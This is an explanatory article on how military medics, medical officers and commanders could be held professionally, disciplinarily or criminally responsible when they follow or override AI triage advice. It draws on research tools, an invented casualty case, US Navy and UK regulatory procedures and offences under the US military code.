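# Professional, disciplinary and criminal responsibility of medics and commanders who follow algorithmic triage advice

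## What is algorithmic triage advice, and who can be called to account for it?

Triage is sorting casualties when there are more than the people on hand can treat at once. Whoever does the sorting decides who gets care first, who waits and, in the worst conditions, who will probably die untreated. In armed forces, that person is often a medic, an enlisted soldier or sailor who is trained in emergency care but usually has no clinician's licence. Algorithmic triage advice is software output that ranks casualties, or assigns them a treatment or evacuation category, and that a human may accept or reject.

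Researchers working with American, British and Ukrainian medics are testing software of this kind, along with related tools that advise on treatment. If a casualty dies after a medic follows the advice, the case could go before a licensing or certifying body, a court-martial or, in the most serious circumstances, a war-crimes court. No court has yet decided such a case, so any answer has to apply existing rules on negligence, orders and care of the wounded to facts that the rules' drafters did not have in mind.

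### Triage categories, and the difference between expectant and dead

The United States military teaches frontline care through Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC), a set of guidelines for treating the wounded before they reach a hospital. *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines* describes triage in two passes. The medic first separates casualties who need an immediate lifesaving intervention from those who do not, then sorts everyone by need for treatment and evacuation. Urgent casualties have life-threatening wounds and will survive only with immediate surgery, rapid resuscitation or other advanced treatment. Priority casualties have serious wounds that also need surgery or advanced care, but can wait longer for it. The routine group includes both people with minimal injuries and expectant casualties, "for whom lifesaving interventions will be minimized."

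An expectant casualty is alive, but the medic withholds treatment for now because survival looks unlikely with the resources available. The category is therefore a judgement about supplies, time and staff as much as about wounds. The same wounded man may be expectant at a roadside with one medic and urgent an hour later, when a surgical team arrives.

Civilian protocols distinguish the dying from the dead more clearly. SALT, an American system for incidents with many patients, has a separate grey category for "expectant" patients, whom responders expect to die. Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* credits this category with ending responders' consternation over patients who were dying but not yet dead. In Sacramento County's version, a patient counts as dead if they do not breathe on their own after a responder opens the airway. A patient is expectant if survival is unlikely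 given the available resources and at least one of four signs is present: no response to commands and no purposeful movement, no peripheral pulse, obvious respiratory distress, or life-threatening external bleeding. Expectant patients should still receive resuscitation or comfort care when resources allow. Responders should recheck even the patients they have marked dead.

Military practice can blur the line between expectant and dead. JSOM's *PJ MED OPS Handbook 8th Ed*, a manual for American pararescue medics, puts both in one row, with examples that run from obvious death to burns over more than 70% of the body. According to the notes below the row, categories can change and constant reassessment is mandatory. That requirement has legal weight because an expectant soldier, unlike a dead one, is still a patient and is owed reassessment. A medic who treats the two labels as equivalent could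 therefore fail a casualty even if the first label was right.

### What the tools do and how far each has got

Drones account for much of the interest in these tools. Western armies used to count on flying the wounded to surgery within the "golden hour" after injury. In *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments*, Tran (2026) explains that this is often no longer possible because small drones watch and strike evacuation routes, and an enemy can locate a unit by its radio signals. The wounded wait longer, often with nobody more senior than a medic to care for them and no safe way to call a doctor.

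The research closest to the triage decision itself is In the Moment, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. According to its manager, Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the aim is to build algorithmic decision makers that share key decision-making attributes with trusted humans. The programme calls this "alignment" and measures it by whether the software would choose as a particular person would in hard cases with several defensible answers, not by whether the choice is medically correct.

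The published numbers come from American participants. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each participant first responded to scenarios that measured four attributes: how far they ranked patients by moral responsibility for the situation, how far they favoured their own unit, how much weight they gave their own safety, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with those already found. The researchers then showed them decisions by software with a profile similar to theirs, software with a dissimilar profile, and a baseline version not adjusted to any profile.

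When participants had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they delegated to the aligned version 85% of the time. Alignment had a much weaker relationship with their trust ratings. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. A medic who has to pick one of two programs will therefore tend to pick the one that decides as they would. This finding concerns preference and does not take patients' survival into account.

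In October 2025 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials using DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Medics of 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the design. Researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, using simulated mass-casualty events with no correct answer. They looked at four factors: merit (for instance, whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first), affiliation, likely quality of life and life expectancy. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them, and the participant decided whether to trust it enough to delegate.

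The researchers told participants only after the exercise that they had been dealing with an AI. This kept attitudes to machines from affecting the result, which helps in testing whether people delegate to those who share their priorities. However, the trial did not test how a medic treats advice that visibly comes from a tablet. Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no figures.

In the Moment is still at the research stage. DARPA (2023) said its framework would inform future operational systems if the underlying technology succeeded. Kitware, which worked on the first phase, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the second phase extends the work to cybersecurity. McVay and colleagues list emergency back-up for medics among possible later uses.

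ATRACT, a British project involving several universities, is designed for situations where a medic may be unable to reach the casualty. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) combine drone video with readings from a chest sensor that records heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. The software classifies the injury as low, mild or severe, and a medic makes the final decision. To train and test it, the researchers filmed school cadets acting out an arm injury, a head injury, a limp and a collapse, as well as crawling and running unhurt. The cadets were healthy, so the researchers altered some of their vital signs to resemble those in intensive-care patients' records.

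The best versions of the system recognised the action correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for video alone. Nearly all of Ahmad and colleagues' accuracy figures are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a very small test set. The remaining errors were in the injured classes, and one version mistook an arm injury for a collapse. Recognising an acted limp also does not show that the system can judge whether a bleeding man will live. Ahmad and colleagues call the system limited for battlefield use at present, and Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system*, state that this version will not be deployed.

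*AI戰場醫療新突破* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language round-up of foreign reports, describes ALICE, one of two assistants that drew press attention in September 2026. The Ukrainian trauma surgeon Roman Kuziv leads development of the app, which runs on Google's Gemini model. The user photographs a wound and answers questions, and the app returns Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC) guidance. It has voice prompts and separate modes for medics and for soldiers with no medical training. Ukrainian medics are testing it in the field to find what needs fixing.

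FieldCare GPT, from the University of Pittsburgh, is a chatbot that runs on a laptop without an internet connection and draws on 29 military medical texts. Tran, one of its inventors, asked it 14 questions about burns, crush injuries and other trauma, and had experts judge the replies. On average, they found 95.2% of the replies acceptable; their objections concerned wording and the order of steps. Each reply took about 48 seconds, which is a long delay for a casualty with arterial bleeding. Tran's team has since begun a study with 200 prompts and has run the chatbot alongside two training courses for American law-enforcement officers.

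Both assistants advise on how to treat a patient. Neither 葉 nor Tran describes a function that ranks casualties, so on present evidence the assistants are related to algorithmic triage advice but are not examples of it. Adding triage may be a small step, though. BATDOK, a mobile record of injuries and treatment that BAE Systems is developing with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is to gain AI decision support under a new contract. MedTech Spectrum's *BAE Systems to Develop AI-Powered Software for Enhanced Battlefield Medical Care* lists better triage among the goals. There is also one report of software that prioritised patients in Ukraine. The American College of Surgeons summarised a study by Evgeni Kolesnikov, a doctor in Kyiv, in which triage algorithms directed scarce morphine, ketamine and tranexamic acid (a drug that reduces bleeding) to the patients most likely to survive.

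None of these accounts describes a casualty-ranking tool that an armed force issues to its medics as standard equipment. ALICE is the closest to that stage, but it is still being tested.

### An invented case

The legal questions are easier to follow with one set of facts. The following case is invented.

A medic reaches three casualties and can treat only one at a time. The medic's tablet reads sensors on their bodies and assigns each casualty a triage category. One casualty, a comrade from the medic's unit, has a faulty sensor, and the tablet marks him expectant. The medic treats another casualty, and the comrade dies. A later review estimates that he had a 70% chance of survival with immediate care.

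In the ATRACT trials, the software lost track of who was who when cadets overlapped or walked out of the drone's view. Ahmad and colleagues had to correct the matching so that one person's vital signs weren't paired with another person's video.

The case has five variants:

- *No warning sign.* Nothing the medic can see or feel in the time available contradicts the tablet.
- *Visible warning sign.* The comrade is talking and has a strong pulse.
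- *Ordered reliance.* Unit orders forbid the medic to override the tablet without a medical officer's agreement, and the radio is down.
- *Enemy ranked last.* Someone has set the software to put enemy wounded at the bottom of the list, and a prisoner dies.
- *Override.* The tablet's advice is sound. The medic rejects it, and the patient dies.

Under Sacramento County's definition, a man who talks sensibly and has a strong pulse passes two of the four checks, but he could still be expectant because of respiratory distress or severe bleeding. His speech and pulse give the medic a reason to look again, without proving the tablet wrong. How much time the medic had to look will matter a great deal.

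In the variant where the enemy is ranked last, the software works as configured, so attention shifts from the sensor to whoever chose the setting. The override variant tests the opposite mistake, in which a medic rejects advice that was correct. A medic therefore cannot escape all risk by distrusting the tablet.

The 70% figure makes it more likely than not that immediate care would have saved the comrade, which would satisfy a body that decides on the balance of probabilities. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a prosecutor who had to prove that the medic's choice caused the death would have to address the 30% chance that the comrade would have died anyway. Some offences don't require proof that the choice caused the death, because they punish the failure of duty itself. The figure also doesn't account for the other two casualties, one of whom would have waited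 longer if the medic had gone to the comrade first.

### The people in the chain

The medic made the last decision before the death, but four other people made earlier ones. A medical officer, meaning a commissioned doctor or equivalent, supervises the medic's clinical work and may have taught the medic how far to rely on the tablet. The unit commander put the tablet into use and, in the ordered reliance variant, signed the order against overriding it. An approving official accepted the product for service based on some test evidence, knowing it had some rate of error. The developer decided what the software does with an implausible reading. If the screen had shown "no reliable signal" instead of "expectant", the medic might have gone to check.

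Designers of current tools leave the decision to the medic. For ATRACT, Lee and colleagues write that responsibility for triage decisions stays with a suitably qualified medical person, who must be able to explain why they acted as they did on the drone's recommendations. 葉 reports that the two chatbots are also meant as "decision assist". But a design document does not bind a court, and a medic under orders not to override the tool has much less to decide than "decision assist" implies. Lee and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They list over-reliance as a risk and say that trustworthiness depends partly on closing responsibility gaps, which are harms for which it seems someone should be held responsible, although no human meets the conditions for responsibility.

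### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things here. Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame, given what they knew, what they could have done and the pressure they were under. They can be morally responsible without a ruling from any institution, and even after an acquittal.

Medical personnel are professionally responsible to the bodies that allow them to practise. A medical officer normally holds a licence and privileges, while a medic usually has only a certification. Privileges are a military health authority's permission for a named clinician to perform defined kinds of care. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent practitioner with the same training would have done in the same circumstances, so it can vary greatly with the setting. Lee and colleagues observe that, for their own system, losing five casualties out of ten might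 count as poor performance in a fairly calm setting, while saving one in ten under fire might count as success.

Disciplinary responsibility is responsibility to the armed force. Its consequences range from a reprimand to trial for a military offence such as dereliction of duty, which means failing in a duty that the person knew or should have known about. Criminal responsibility is for offences such as manslaughter or war crimes, and it generally requires a particular state of mind (mens rea). The two overlap, because a court-martial can try ordinary crimes as well as military ones, and in the United States a conviction for a purely military offence can itself be a criminal conviction.

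A person can bear one of these forms of responsibility without bearing the others. For example, a health authority might restrict a medical officer's privileges for poor supervision that no prosecutor would charge as a crime. Claims for compensation against the state or a manufacturer are a separate matter.

### Degrees of fault

Responsibility depends largely on how badly someone behaved and on their state of mind. Lawyers rank the possibilities roughly in order of seriousness. The examples below use the medic and the comrade, but a real tribunal would want to know far more about the circumstances.

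| Degree of fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple negligence | Failure to take the care a reasonably careful person would have taken in the same circumstances | The medic has a spare moment to check the comrade's pulse and does not use it |
| Culpable or gross negligence | A much more serious lack of care; "culpable" is the term in United States military law and includes disregard of foreseeable consequences, while "gross" is the English term | The comrade calls out repeatedly, nothing prevents the medic from going to him, and the medic never does |
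| Recklessness | Awareness of a serious risk, and taking it without good reason | The medic suspects that the sensor has failed and leaves the label unchecked to save trouble |
| Knowledge | Awareness that a fact is true or that a result is practically certain | The medic is free to treat the comrade, knows he will die otherwise, and leaves him |
| Intent | Acting, or failing to act, in order to bring about the result | The medic leaves the comrade because the medic wants him dead |

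A medic may know that an expectant casualty will die and still be right to leave him, because triage sometimes demands that choice. The decision is justified if there was good reason to spend the time on someone else.

People in the chain can also bear different degrees of fault for the same death. If the medic had no warning sign, the medic may have done nothing wrong. The approving official's conduct could amount to recklessness if the official had read a test report describing the sensor fault and still issued the tablets without warning the units.

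## Can a medic or doctor lose a licence, privileges or certification?

A medic or doctor can lose a licence, privileges or certification even for conduct that is not a crime. Simple negligence can be enough to start a professional review, and the reviewers usually have to decide only what probably happened. What a person can lose depends on which credentials and privileges they hold.

### Who holds what

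A state board licenses an American military doctor, and a military health authority grants the doctor's privileges. The armed forces can take away privileges but only the state board can revoke a licence, so a surgeon can lose the privilege to operate and still be a licensed doctor. Nurses in advanced roles usually hold both a licence and privileges, while other nurses have only a licence.

Most enlisted medics have neither a licence nor privileges. They treat casualties under authority that a medical officer delegates through training, protocols and standing orders. The US Army requires its combat medics to hold an emergency medical technician certificate from the National Registry of Emergency Medical Technicians, a private non-profit body, and a medic who loses the certificate can lose the job too. Similarly, most British combat medical technicians are on no statutory register, although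 army doctors register with the General Medical Council (GMC) and paramedics with the Health and Care Professions Council.

Because a medic acts under authority delegated by a medical officer, reviewers have reason to examine the officer's conduct too. They might ask whether the officer taught the medic to check a pulse before accepting an expectant label, and whether the officer knew that the sensors sometimes fail but didn't tell the medic. A medical officer should not lose privileges merely for a subordinate's mistake, but poor training or supervision would be the officer's own failing. The officer also has more to lose than the medic, because a civilian career in medicine depends on the licence.

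### How the US Navy takes away permission to practise

Defense Department Instruction 6025.13 (July 2023) contains the department's current rules on clinical quality and makes the Navy's surgeon general accountable for the quality of all care under the Secretary of the Navy. *Clinical Adverse Actions and Health Care Related Misconduct* (2025), from the Navy Bureau of Medicine and Surgery, sets out the procedure for removing someone from practice. It applies to medical staff in Navy and Marine Corps units, while hospitals under the Defense Health Agency follow a separate manual. In this section, the medic in the invented case is a Navy corpsman serving with Marines.

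The case starts when the privileging authority, the official who permits clinicians to practise, learns of the comrade's death. The official consults a Navy lawyer and decides whether the corpsman is a danger to other patients. If not, the corpsman can keep working while a peer monitors their performance, and this monitoring does not count as a sanction. If the corpsman is a danger, the official immediately suspends some or all of their practice. Suspended staff should not deploy, so a unit in the field could lose its medic while the case runs.

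An investigating officer, who must be an impartial peer with similar training and practice, then gathers the evidence. Another corpsman, rather than a trauma surgeon, would therefore review the corpsman's choice. The officer decides whether each allegation is more likely than not to be true. The Navy defines the standard of care as the judgements and actions that a discipline generally accepts "as reasonable and appropriate." Corpsmen have no settled practice for triage software yet, so the officer would have to work out what a sensible colleague would have done with the tablet.

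The corpsman receives a redacted copy of the report and has 15 days to respond. A committee of three, including at least one peer, recommends an outcome, and the privileging authority proposes a decision. If the proposed decision would restrict, reduce or revoke the corpsman's practice, the corpsman has 30 days to request a hearing and loses the right to appeal by giving up the hearing.

At the hearing, a panel of at least three people, most of them peers, reviews documents and hears witnesses. The corpsman may bring a lawyer and cross-examine. Courtroom rules of evidence do not apply, and the panel decides by majority vote what probably happened. The privileging authority can depart from the panel's findings but must justify doing so from the hearing record. The corpsman then has ten days to appeal. The surgeon general makes the final decision after a legal review, another peer review and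 a recommendation from a senior panel. If both sides use most of the time allowed, a case can last more than six months.

The Navy then reports the outcome. Some reports go to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments and sanctions that hospitals check before granting privileges. Medical officers and medics face different rules:

| Event | Medical officer with privileges | Medic without privileges |
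|---|---|---|
| Suspension of more than 30 days | Data Bank and state licensing boards | No Data Bank report |
| Final restriction, reduction or revocation | Data Bank, state boards and professional bodies | Any body that licenses, certifies or registers the medic, but not the Data Bank |
| Court-martial conviction or non-judicial punishment connected with patient care | Data Bank, and state boards where appropriate | Data Bank, and certifying bodies where appropriate |

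The last row means that a medic who permanently loses permission to treat patients will not appear in the Data Bank for that reason, but could appear there because of a non-judicial punishment for the same death. This is a fairly mild penalty that a commander imposes without a trial, and the surgeon general decides whether to report it.

The Defense Department has also used the Data Bank to record substandard care of its own troops. The department's *Medical Quality Assurance (MQA) and Clinical Quality Management* (2011), since replaced by the 2023 instruction, required military hospitals to assess whether staff had met the standard of care after any unexpected harm that might cost the government money. If a practitioner's failure to meet the standard contributed to a service member's death, the department had to report it even if nobody had paid compensation. This mattered because American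 law largely bars troops from suing over their medical care.

After a report from the Navy, the state board makes its own decision about a doctor's licence and chooses from its own range of penalties. Under the New Mexico Medical Board's *AI Policy* (2025), these range from a letter of concern or compulsory retraining to revocation, and the board judges the use of AI case by case.

These steps all apply to the provider, not the tablet. The Navy's investigator can recommend reinstatement, monitoring, restriction, reduction, revocation or denial of the provider's privileges. Evidence about the faulty sensor could clear the corpsman, but someone else would have to withdraw the device. Federal law also makes the file confidential, so the dead man's family may never see what the investigator found about the sensor.

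### What counts as competent use of AI advice

Most regulatory guidance on medical AI is written for doctors. The main US document is a policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the country's 70 state medical and osteopathic boards. The FSMB cannot discipline anyone, but the boards' delegates adopted the policy in April 2024.

Under FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), a physician who chooses to use AI is accountable for any harm that follows. Physicians should be able to give a reason for following the software's advice, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who rejects the advice should record why, and the reason should generally be that following it would have meant substandard care.

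The FSMB expects doctors to be able to offer a reasonable interpretation of how software reached its output, and to say why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care. It doesn't expect them to explain the inner workings of software that nobody fully understands. A medic using the tablet might say, "It read a very low pulse and slow breathing." Even that is difficult if the software shows only the word "expectant".

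The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* divides responsibility more explicitly. Doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, while developers, employers and doctors who created, tested or updated a tool remain responsible for that work. This is fairer to a doctor who had no say in buying the tool, but the GMC has no power over a developer who isn't on its register, so the doctor is still the only person it can sanction if it receives a complaint.

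The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, also leaves the final judgement with the clinician in its October 2025 statement on AI. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates. The Medical Council of New Zealand, the country's regulator of doctors, advises in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* that doctors should satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. A medic who is handed a tablet before a patrol has no way to do that and has to trust whoever approved the tool.

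These positions agree on who is responsible but give little help in deciding when to believe the software. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, has pointed out that British professionals have little guidance on whether to rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation. FSMB is working on a more detailed answer. According to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), a group formed in May 2026 will draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a physician, a description that would fit a tablet used by a medic whose radio is down.

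A British inquiry has gone further towards protecting clinicians. Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims and complaints, reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare warned in September 2026 that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. The commission thought clinicians should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. The government accepted the recommendations the following month, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). It still has to turn them into rules. Medical Protection was disappointed that the commission made no specific recommendations on product liability law.

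Regulators have had few chances to apply any of this. The GMC received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025, each about a different doctor, according to Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of a *Health Service Journal* report. It closed six at the first stage and investigated two. It received another six, about five doctors, in the first half of 2026. *Concerns about doctors submitted to GMC jumped by 25% last year* (Dean, 2026) reports that the GMC received 13,645 concerns of all kinds in 2025, so about one in 1,700 involved AI. These numbers are far too small to show how strict the GMC will be.

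### How scarce resources change the standard

A doctor in an ordinary hospital would find it hard to justify leaving a patient with a 70% chance of survival to die untreated. But a lone medic with three casualties at a roadside can't treat them all at once, and the standard of care allows for this because a competent colleague would have faced the same shortage.

The World Medical Association's statement on medical ethics in disasters applies the same idea to triage. A physician who doesn't treat a patient whom the available care cannot save has not failed ethically, if the aim is to save as many people as possible. The physician still owes that patient compassion and should choose between patients on medical grounds alone.

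English judges have made a similar allowance in negligence cases. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1986, a junior doctor had put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, and a premature baby received too much oxygen. Lord Justice Mustill accepted that staff sometimes have to work in what a witness had called "battle conditions," and that courts should be slow to find negligence when someone has to do too many things at once. The court also held that the junior doctor had met the standard by asking a more senior colleague to check the work. The colleague, who missed the mistake, had not. (The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's injury.)

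A medic might compare the tablet to the senior colleague in *Wilsher*, but the comparison holds only partly, because the senior doctor could look at the patient and ask questions, whereas the tablet has only its sensor readings. *Wilsher* still supports a medic who relied on a check that the organisation had told them to rely on, and it supports looking hard at whoever provided the check.

A shortage excuses a medic only for failing to give care that the shortage prevented. A medic who finishes with one casualty and has a free minute can no longer blame a shortage of hands for failing to recheck the comrade. The same is true once help or supplies arrive.

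### The Bawa-Garba case

No regulator has published a decision about a fatal triage error by software, but British regulators and courts have dealt with a death in which a doctor's mistakes combined with a computer failure. In February 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, was covering for absent colleagues. Her consultant was away from the hospital for much of the day. The hospital's computer system failed, delaying Jack's blood results for hours.

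Bawa-Garba also made errors. She at first thought Jack had gastroenteritis and was slow to recognise and treat the infection. When he collapsed that evening, she briefly stopped the resuscitation because she had mistaken him for another child who had a do-not-resuscitate order.

A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015, and she received a suspended prison sentence. In 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her from practice for a year, after considering the hospital's failings. The GMC thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the register because it found that the tribunal had not given the jury's verdict proper weight. In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension.

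The Court of Appeal held that the jury and the tribunal had different tasks. The jury had to decide whether Bawa-Garba's failings that day were bad enough to be a crime, while the tribunal had to decide what was needed to protect patients and keep public confidence in the profession. For that purpose, the tribunal could consider the staffing, the computer failure and her otherwise good record. In 2021, another tribunal found that her fitness to practise was no longer impaired.

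The case offers medics limited reassurance. System failures helped Bawa-Garba stay on the register, but only after two appeals, and they did not prevent a finding against her. The same facts led to suspension, then removal, then suspension again, so a clinician could not have predicted the result with any confidence.

Bawa-Garba's computer failure also differs from the medic's in an important way, because she could see that the blood results were missing. The tablet's faulty sensor produces an answer that looks complete, and the screen gives the medic no reason to look for more. A medic who accepts that answer when there is no warning sign therefore has a better defence than she had. If the comrade is talking, the medic's position is much closer to hers, because information that should have changed the decision was available.

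### Applying the standard to the medic

FSMB's policy doesn't bind an unlicensed corpsman, but a reviewer could reasonably ask the corpsman for the same kind of explanation. In the variant with no warning sign, a good explanation would be "The tablet marked him expectant, nothing I saw suggested otherwise, and the man beside him was bleeding." Most peers would probably find that the corpsman met the standard.

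That could change if the corpsman's training required a hands-on check before anyone accepted an expectant label, because skipping the check would then be a lapse even though nothing looked wrong. If the training didn't mention sensor faults, the reviewer should examine the role of the medical officer who designed the training. FSMB expects physicians to know enough about a tool's design, data and outputs to judge its reliability, so a state board could fairly ask the officer what they knew about the tool.

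Following the tablet is much harder to justify when the comrade is talking and has a strong pulse, signs that any medic knows and can notice in seconds. A competent medic with a few seconds to spare would then check for severe bleeding or trouble breathing, either of which could still justify the label. A medic who lost those seconds to enemy fire or another patient's arterial bleeding may still have met the standard.

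If the reviewers decide that the medic should have looked again, revocation would be a heavy response to one lapse under pressure. The Navy defines incompetence as a lack of knowledge, skill, ability or judgement "to a degree likely to endanger" patients. A single mistake may be evidence of that, but a medic with a good record could argue that it doesn't show an inability to practise. Monitored practice or retraining seems more likely, although the Navy has no fixed scale of penalties and no precedent involving a triage tablet.

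When a medic overrides the algorithm, a reviewer's judgement depends on the medic's reasons. For example, suppose the tablet correctly ranks a quiet casualty with internal bleeding first, but the medic goes to a man who is screaming, and the quiet casualty dies. If the medic checked the quiet man, found a normal pulse and concluded that the reading was wrong, the decision may have been reasonable despite the outcome. If the medic ignored the tablet because "those things never work," a reviewer would want to know what the medic based that on, since general distrust of software is not a clinical reason.

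Following the tablet's advice is probably still safer for the medic's career. Overriding it leaves a record of disagreement that an investigator will later read knowing the outcome. FSMB asks for reasons whether the medic follows or overrides the advice, which should reduce this imbalance but won't remove it, because it is easier to explain following issued equipment than trusting one's own judgement over it. A unit that wants medics to use their judgement would have to protect those who reject advice for sensible reasons and turn out to be wrong.

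### Can anyone review an output in seconds?

FSMB treats a failure to apply human judgement to "any output of AI" as a breach of professional duty. Applying that judgement is demanding but possible in an outpatient clinic. A medic with three casualties may have a few seconds for each, and can't see how the tablet combined its readings. The medic glances at the screen, finds the label plausible and moves on. It is hard to say what that glance added, particularly since people tend to accept a machine's output even when evidence contradicts it. On this view, the duty of review only settles in advance who will be blamed, without protecting the patient.

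Regulators' best reply is that a medic can review the label by looking for the few signs that would make it doubtful, such as a casualty who answers questions, without working out the answer again. Medics already learn to make quick checks like these without a tablet. The standard of care also adjusts to the time available, so nobody has to perform a ten-minute assessment in ten seconds.

Much of the judgement can also take place before the patrol. FSMB says hospitals and other organisations should train physicians in the AI tools they choose, share reports on the tools' performance and review the tools regularly. The military equivalent would be to teach medics how often the sensors fail and what a failure looks like. Checking a chest sensor takes two seconds, but a medic may not think to do it without knowing that a loose one produces a false "expectant" label.

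This reply works when there is something for the medic to notice, but not in the variant with no warning sign, where no check the medic had time to make would have saved the comrade. A duty of review would achieve nothing there, and a fair tribunal should find that the medic did nothing wrong. The National Commission's principle about risks that clinicians can't realistically manage leads to the same result.

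Professional disciplinary bodies then have few options beyond examining the medical officer's training and supervision. If the real failure was a decision to issue tablets with a known sensor fault, the person who made that decision may be an engineer or procurement official with no licence or privileges to lose.

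## When does following or rejecting the advice become a military offence?

A court-martial decides whether a medic committed an offence on a particular day and can send the medic to prison, whereas a professional review decides whether the medic should go on treating patients. The prosecution must prove every part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, but the fault does not have to be any worse than in a professional review. Simple negligence is enough for the least serious offence.

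The American offences come from the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute that governs the conduct of service members. Neither following bad advice nor rejecting good advice is an offence in itself. The prosecution has to show that the medic failed in a duty or killed someone through lack of care.

### Dereliction of duty

Article 92(3) of the code punishes anyone who is derelict in the performance of their duties. The Manual for Courts-Martial, in which the President sets out rules for applying the code, divides the offence into elements. In the Department of Defense's wording, the prosecution must prove that:

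- the accused had certain duties;
- the accused knew of the duties, or reasonably should have known of them;
- the accused was derelict in performing them, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency; and
- if the charge alleges it, the dereliction resulted in death or grievous bodily harm.

*Article 92 UCMJ Dereliction of Duty*, a guide from a military defence firm, reproduces the definitions that judges read to court-martial panels, the military equivalent of juries. Under these definitions, neglect means simple negligence, and culpable inefficiency means performing a duty badly with no reasonable excuse. Wilful dereliction is intentional, and the prosecution must prove that the accused actually knew of the duty.

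Suppose a unit's procedures require medics to feel for a pulse before accepting an expectant label. A medic who has time to do this but forgets is negligent at most, while one who remembers the rule, has time to follow it and chooses not to is wilfully derelict. If the casualty dies as a result, the wilfully derelict medic can be guilty of dereliction resulting in death, which does not require any intent to kill or injure.

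The Manual also protects people who fail through ineptitude. Its example is a recruit who tries hard throughout rifle training but still cannot shoot well enough to qualify. A newly trained medic who checks a comrade's pulse and honestly misreads it could also argue ineptitude, but that argument would not help a medic who knew how to check and never tried.

### Negligent homicide and involuntary manslaughter

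Negligent homicide falls under Article 134, the code's general article. The prosecution must prove that someone died, that the accused's act or failure to act caused the death, that the killing was unlawful and that the accused showed simple negligence. It must also prove that the conduct was prejudicial to good order and discipline, or likely to bring discredit on the armed forces.

The accused must also have had a duty to take care. *United States v. Gargus*, an appeal about a soldier who died after inhaling an anaesthetic, explains that not every careless act that leads to a death is a crime. The duty is rarely hard to establish when the accused is a medic, whose job is to care for casualties.

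Involuntary manslaughter under Article 119 requires culpable rather than simple negligence. The 1984 Manual's examples, which *Involuntary Manslaughter Article 119 B 2 Ucmj Contd 21* repeats for military police, include holding target practice in the direction of an occupied house, and pointing a pistol at someone as a joke, then pulling the trigger without checking that it is unloaded.

A poor decision made in a few seconds, with three people bleeding, is far from a military offence, but a medic who has no other patient, hears a comrade calling for help and never goes to him comes much closer to committing one. Prosecutors have charged a military medic, Navy corpsman Eric Gilmet, with involuntary manslaughter, but the case ended before trial.

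The table gives the maximum punishments under the 2024 Manual, the current edition on the Department of Defense's *Current Publications* page. The figures for negligent dereliction come from *UCMJ Article 92*, by Joseph L. Jordan's military defence practice, and the figure for negligent homicide comes from the Bilecki Law Group, another military defence practice. A dishonorable discharge is a more severe punishment than a bad-conduct discharge.

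| Offence | Fault | Must the prosecution prove that it caused the death? | Maximum confinement | Other maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent dereliction | Simple negligence or culpable inefficiency | No | 3 months | Loss of two-thirds of pay for 3 months |
| Wilful dereliction | Intentional failure in a known duty | No | 6 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
| Negligent dereliction resulting in death | Simple negligence or culpable inefficiency | Yes | 18 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
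| Wilful dereliction resulting in death | Intentional failure in a known duty | Yes | 2 years | Dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay |
| Negligent homicide | Simple negligence | Yes | 3 years | Dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Culpable negligence | Yes | 10 years | Dishonorable discharge, loss of all pay |

For offences committed after 27 December 2023, judges also work within sentencing ranges, the lowest of which runs up to 12 months. The limit for negligent dereliction is still three months, because the lower figure applies, according to a note in the *UCMJ Maximum Punishments Chart after 27 Dec 2023 UCMJ* (2024).

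A medic whose careless omission causes a death can therefore face either 18 months or three years, depending on which charge the prosecutor chooses.

### Does simple negligence apply to professional judgement?

In *United States v. Lawson* (1993), the court rejected a Marine officer's argument that simple negligence is too strict a test for difficult decisions made under pressure. A medic might raise the same objection.

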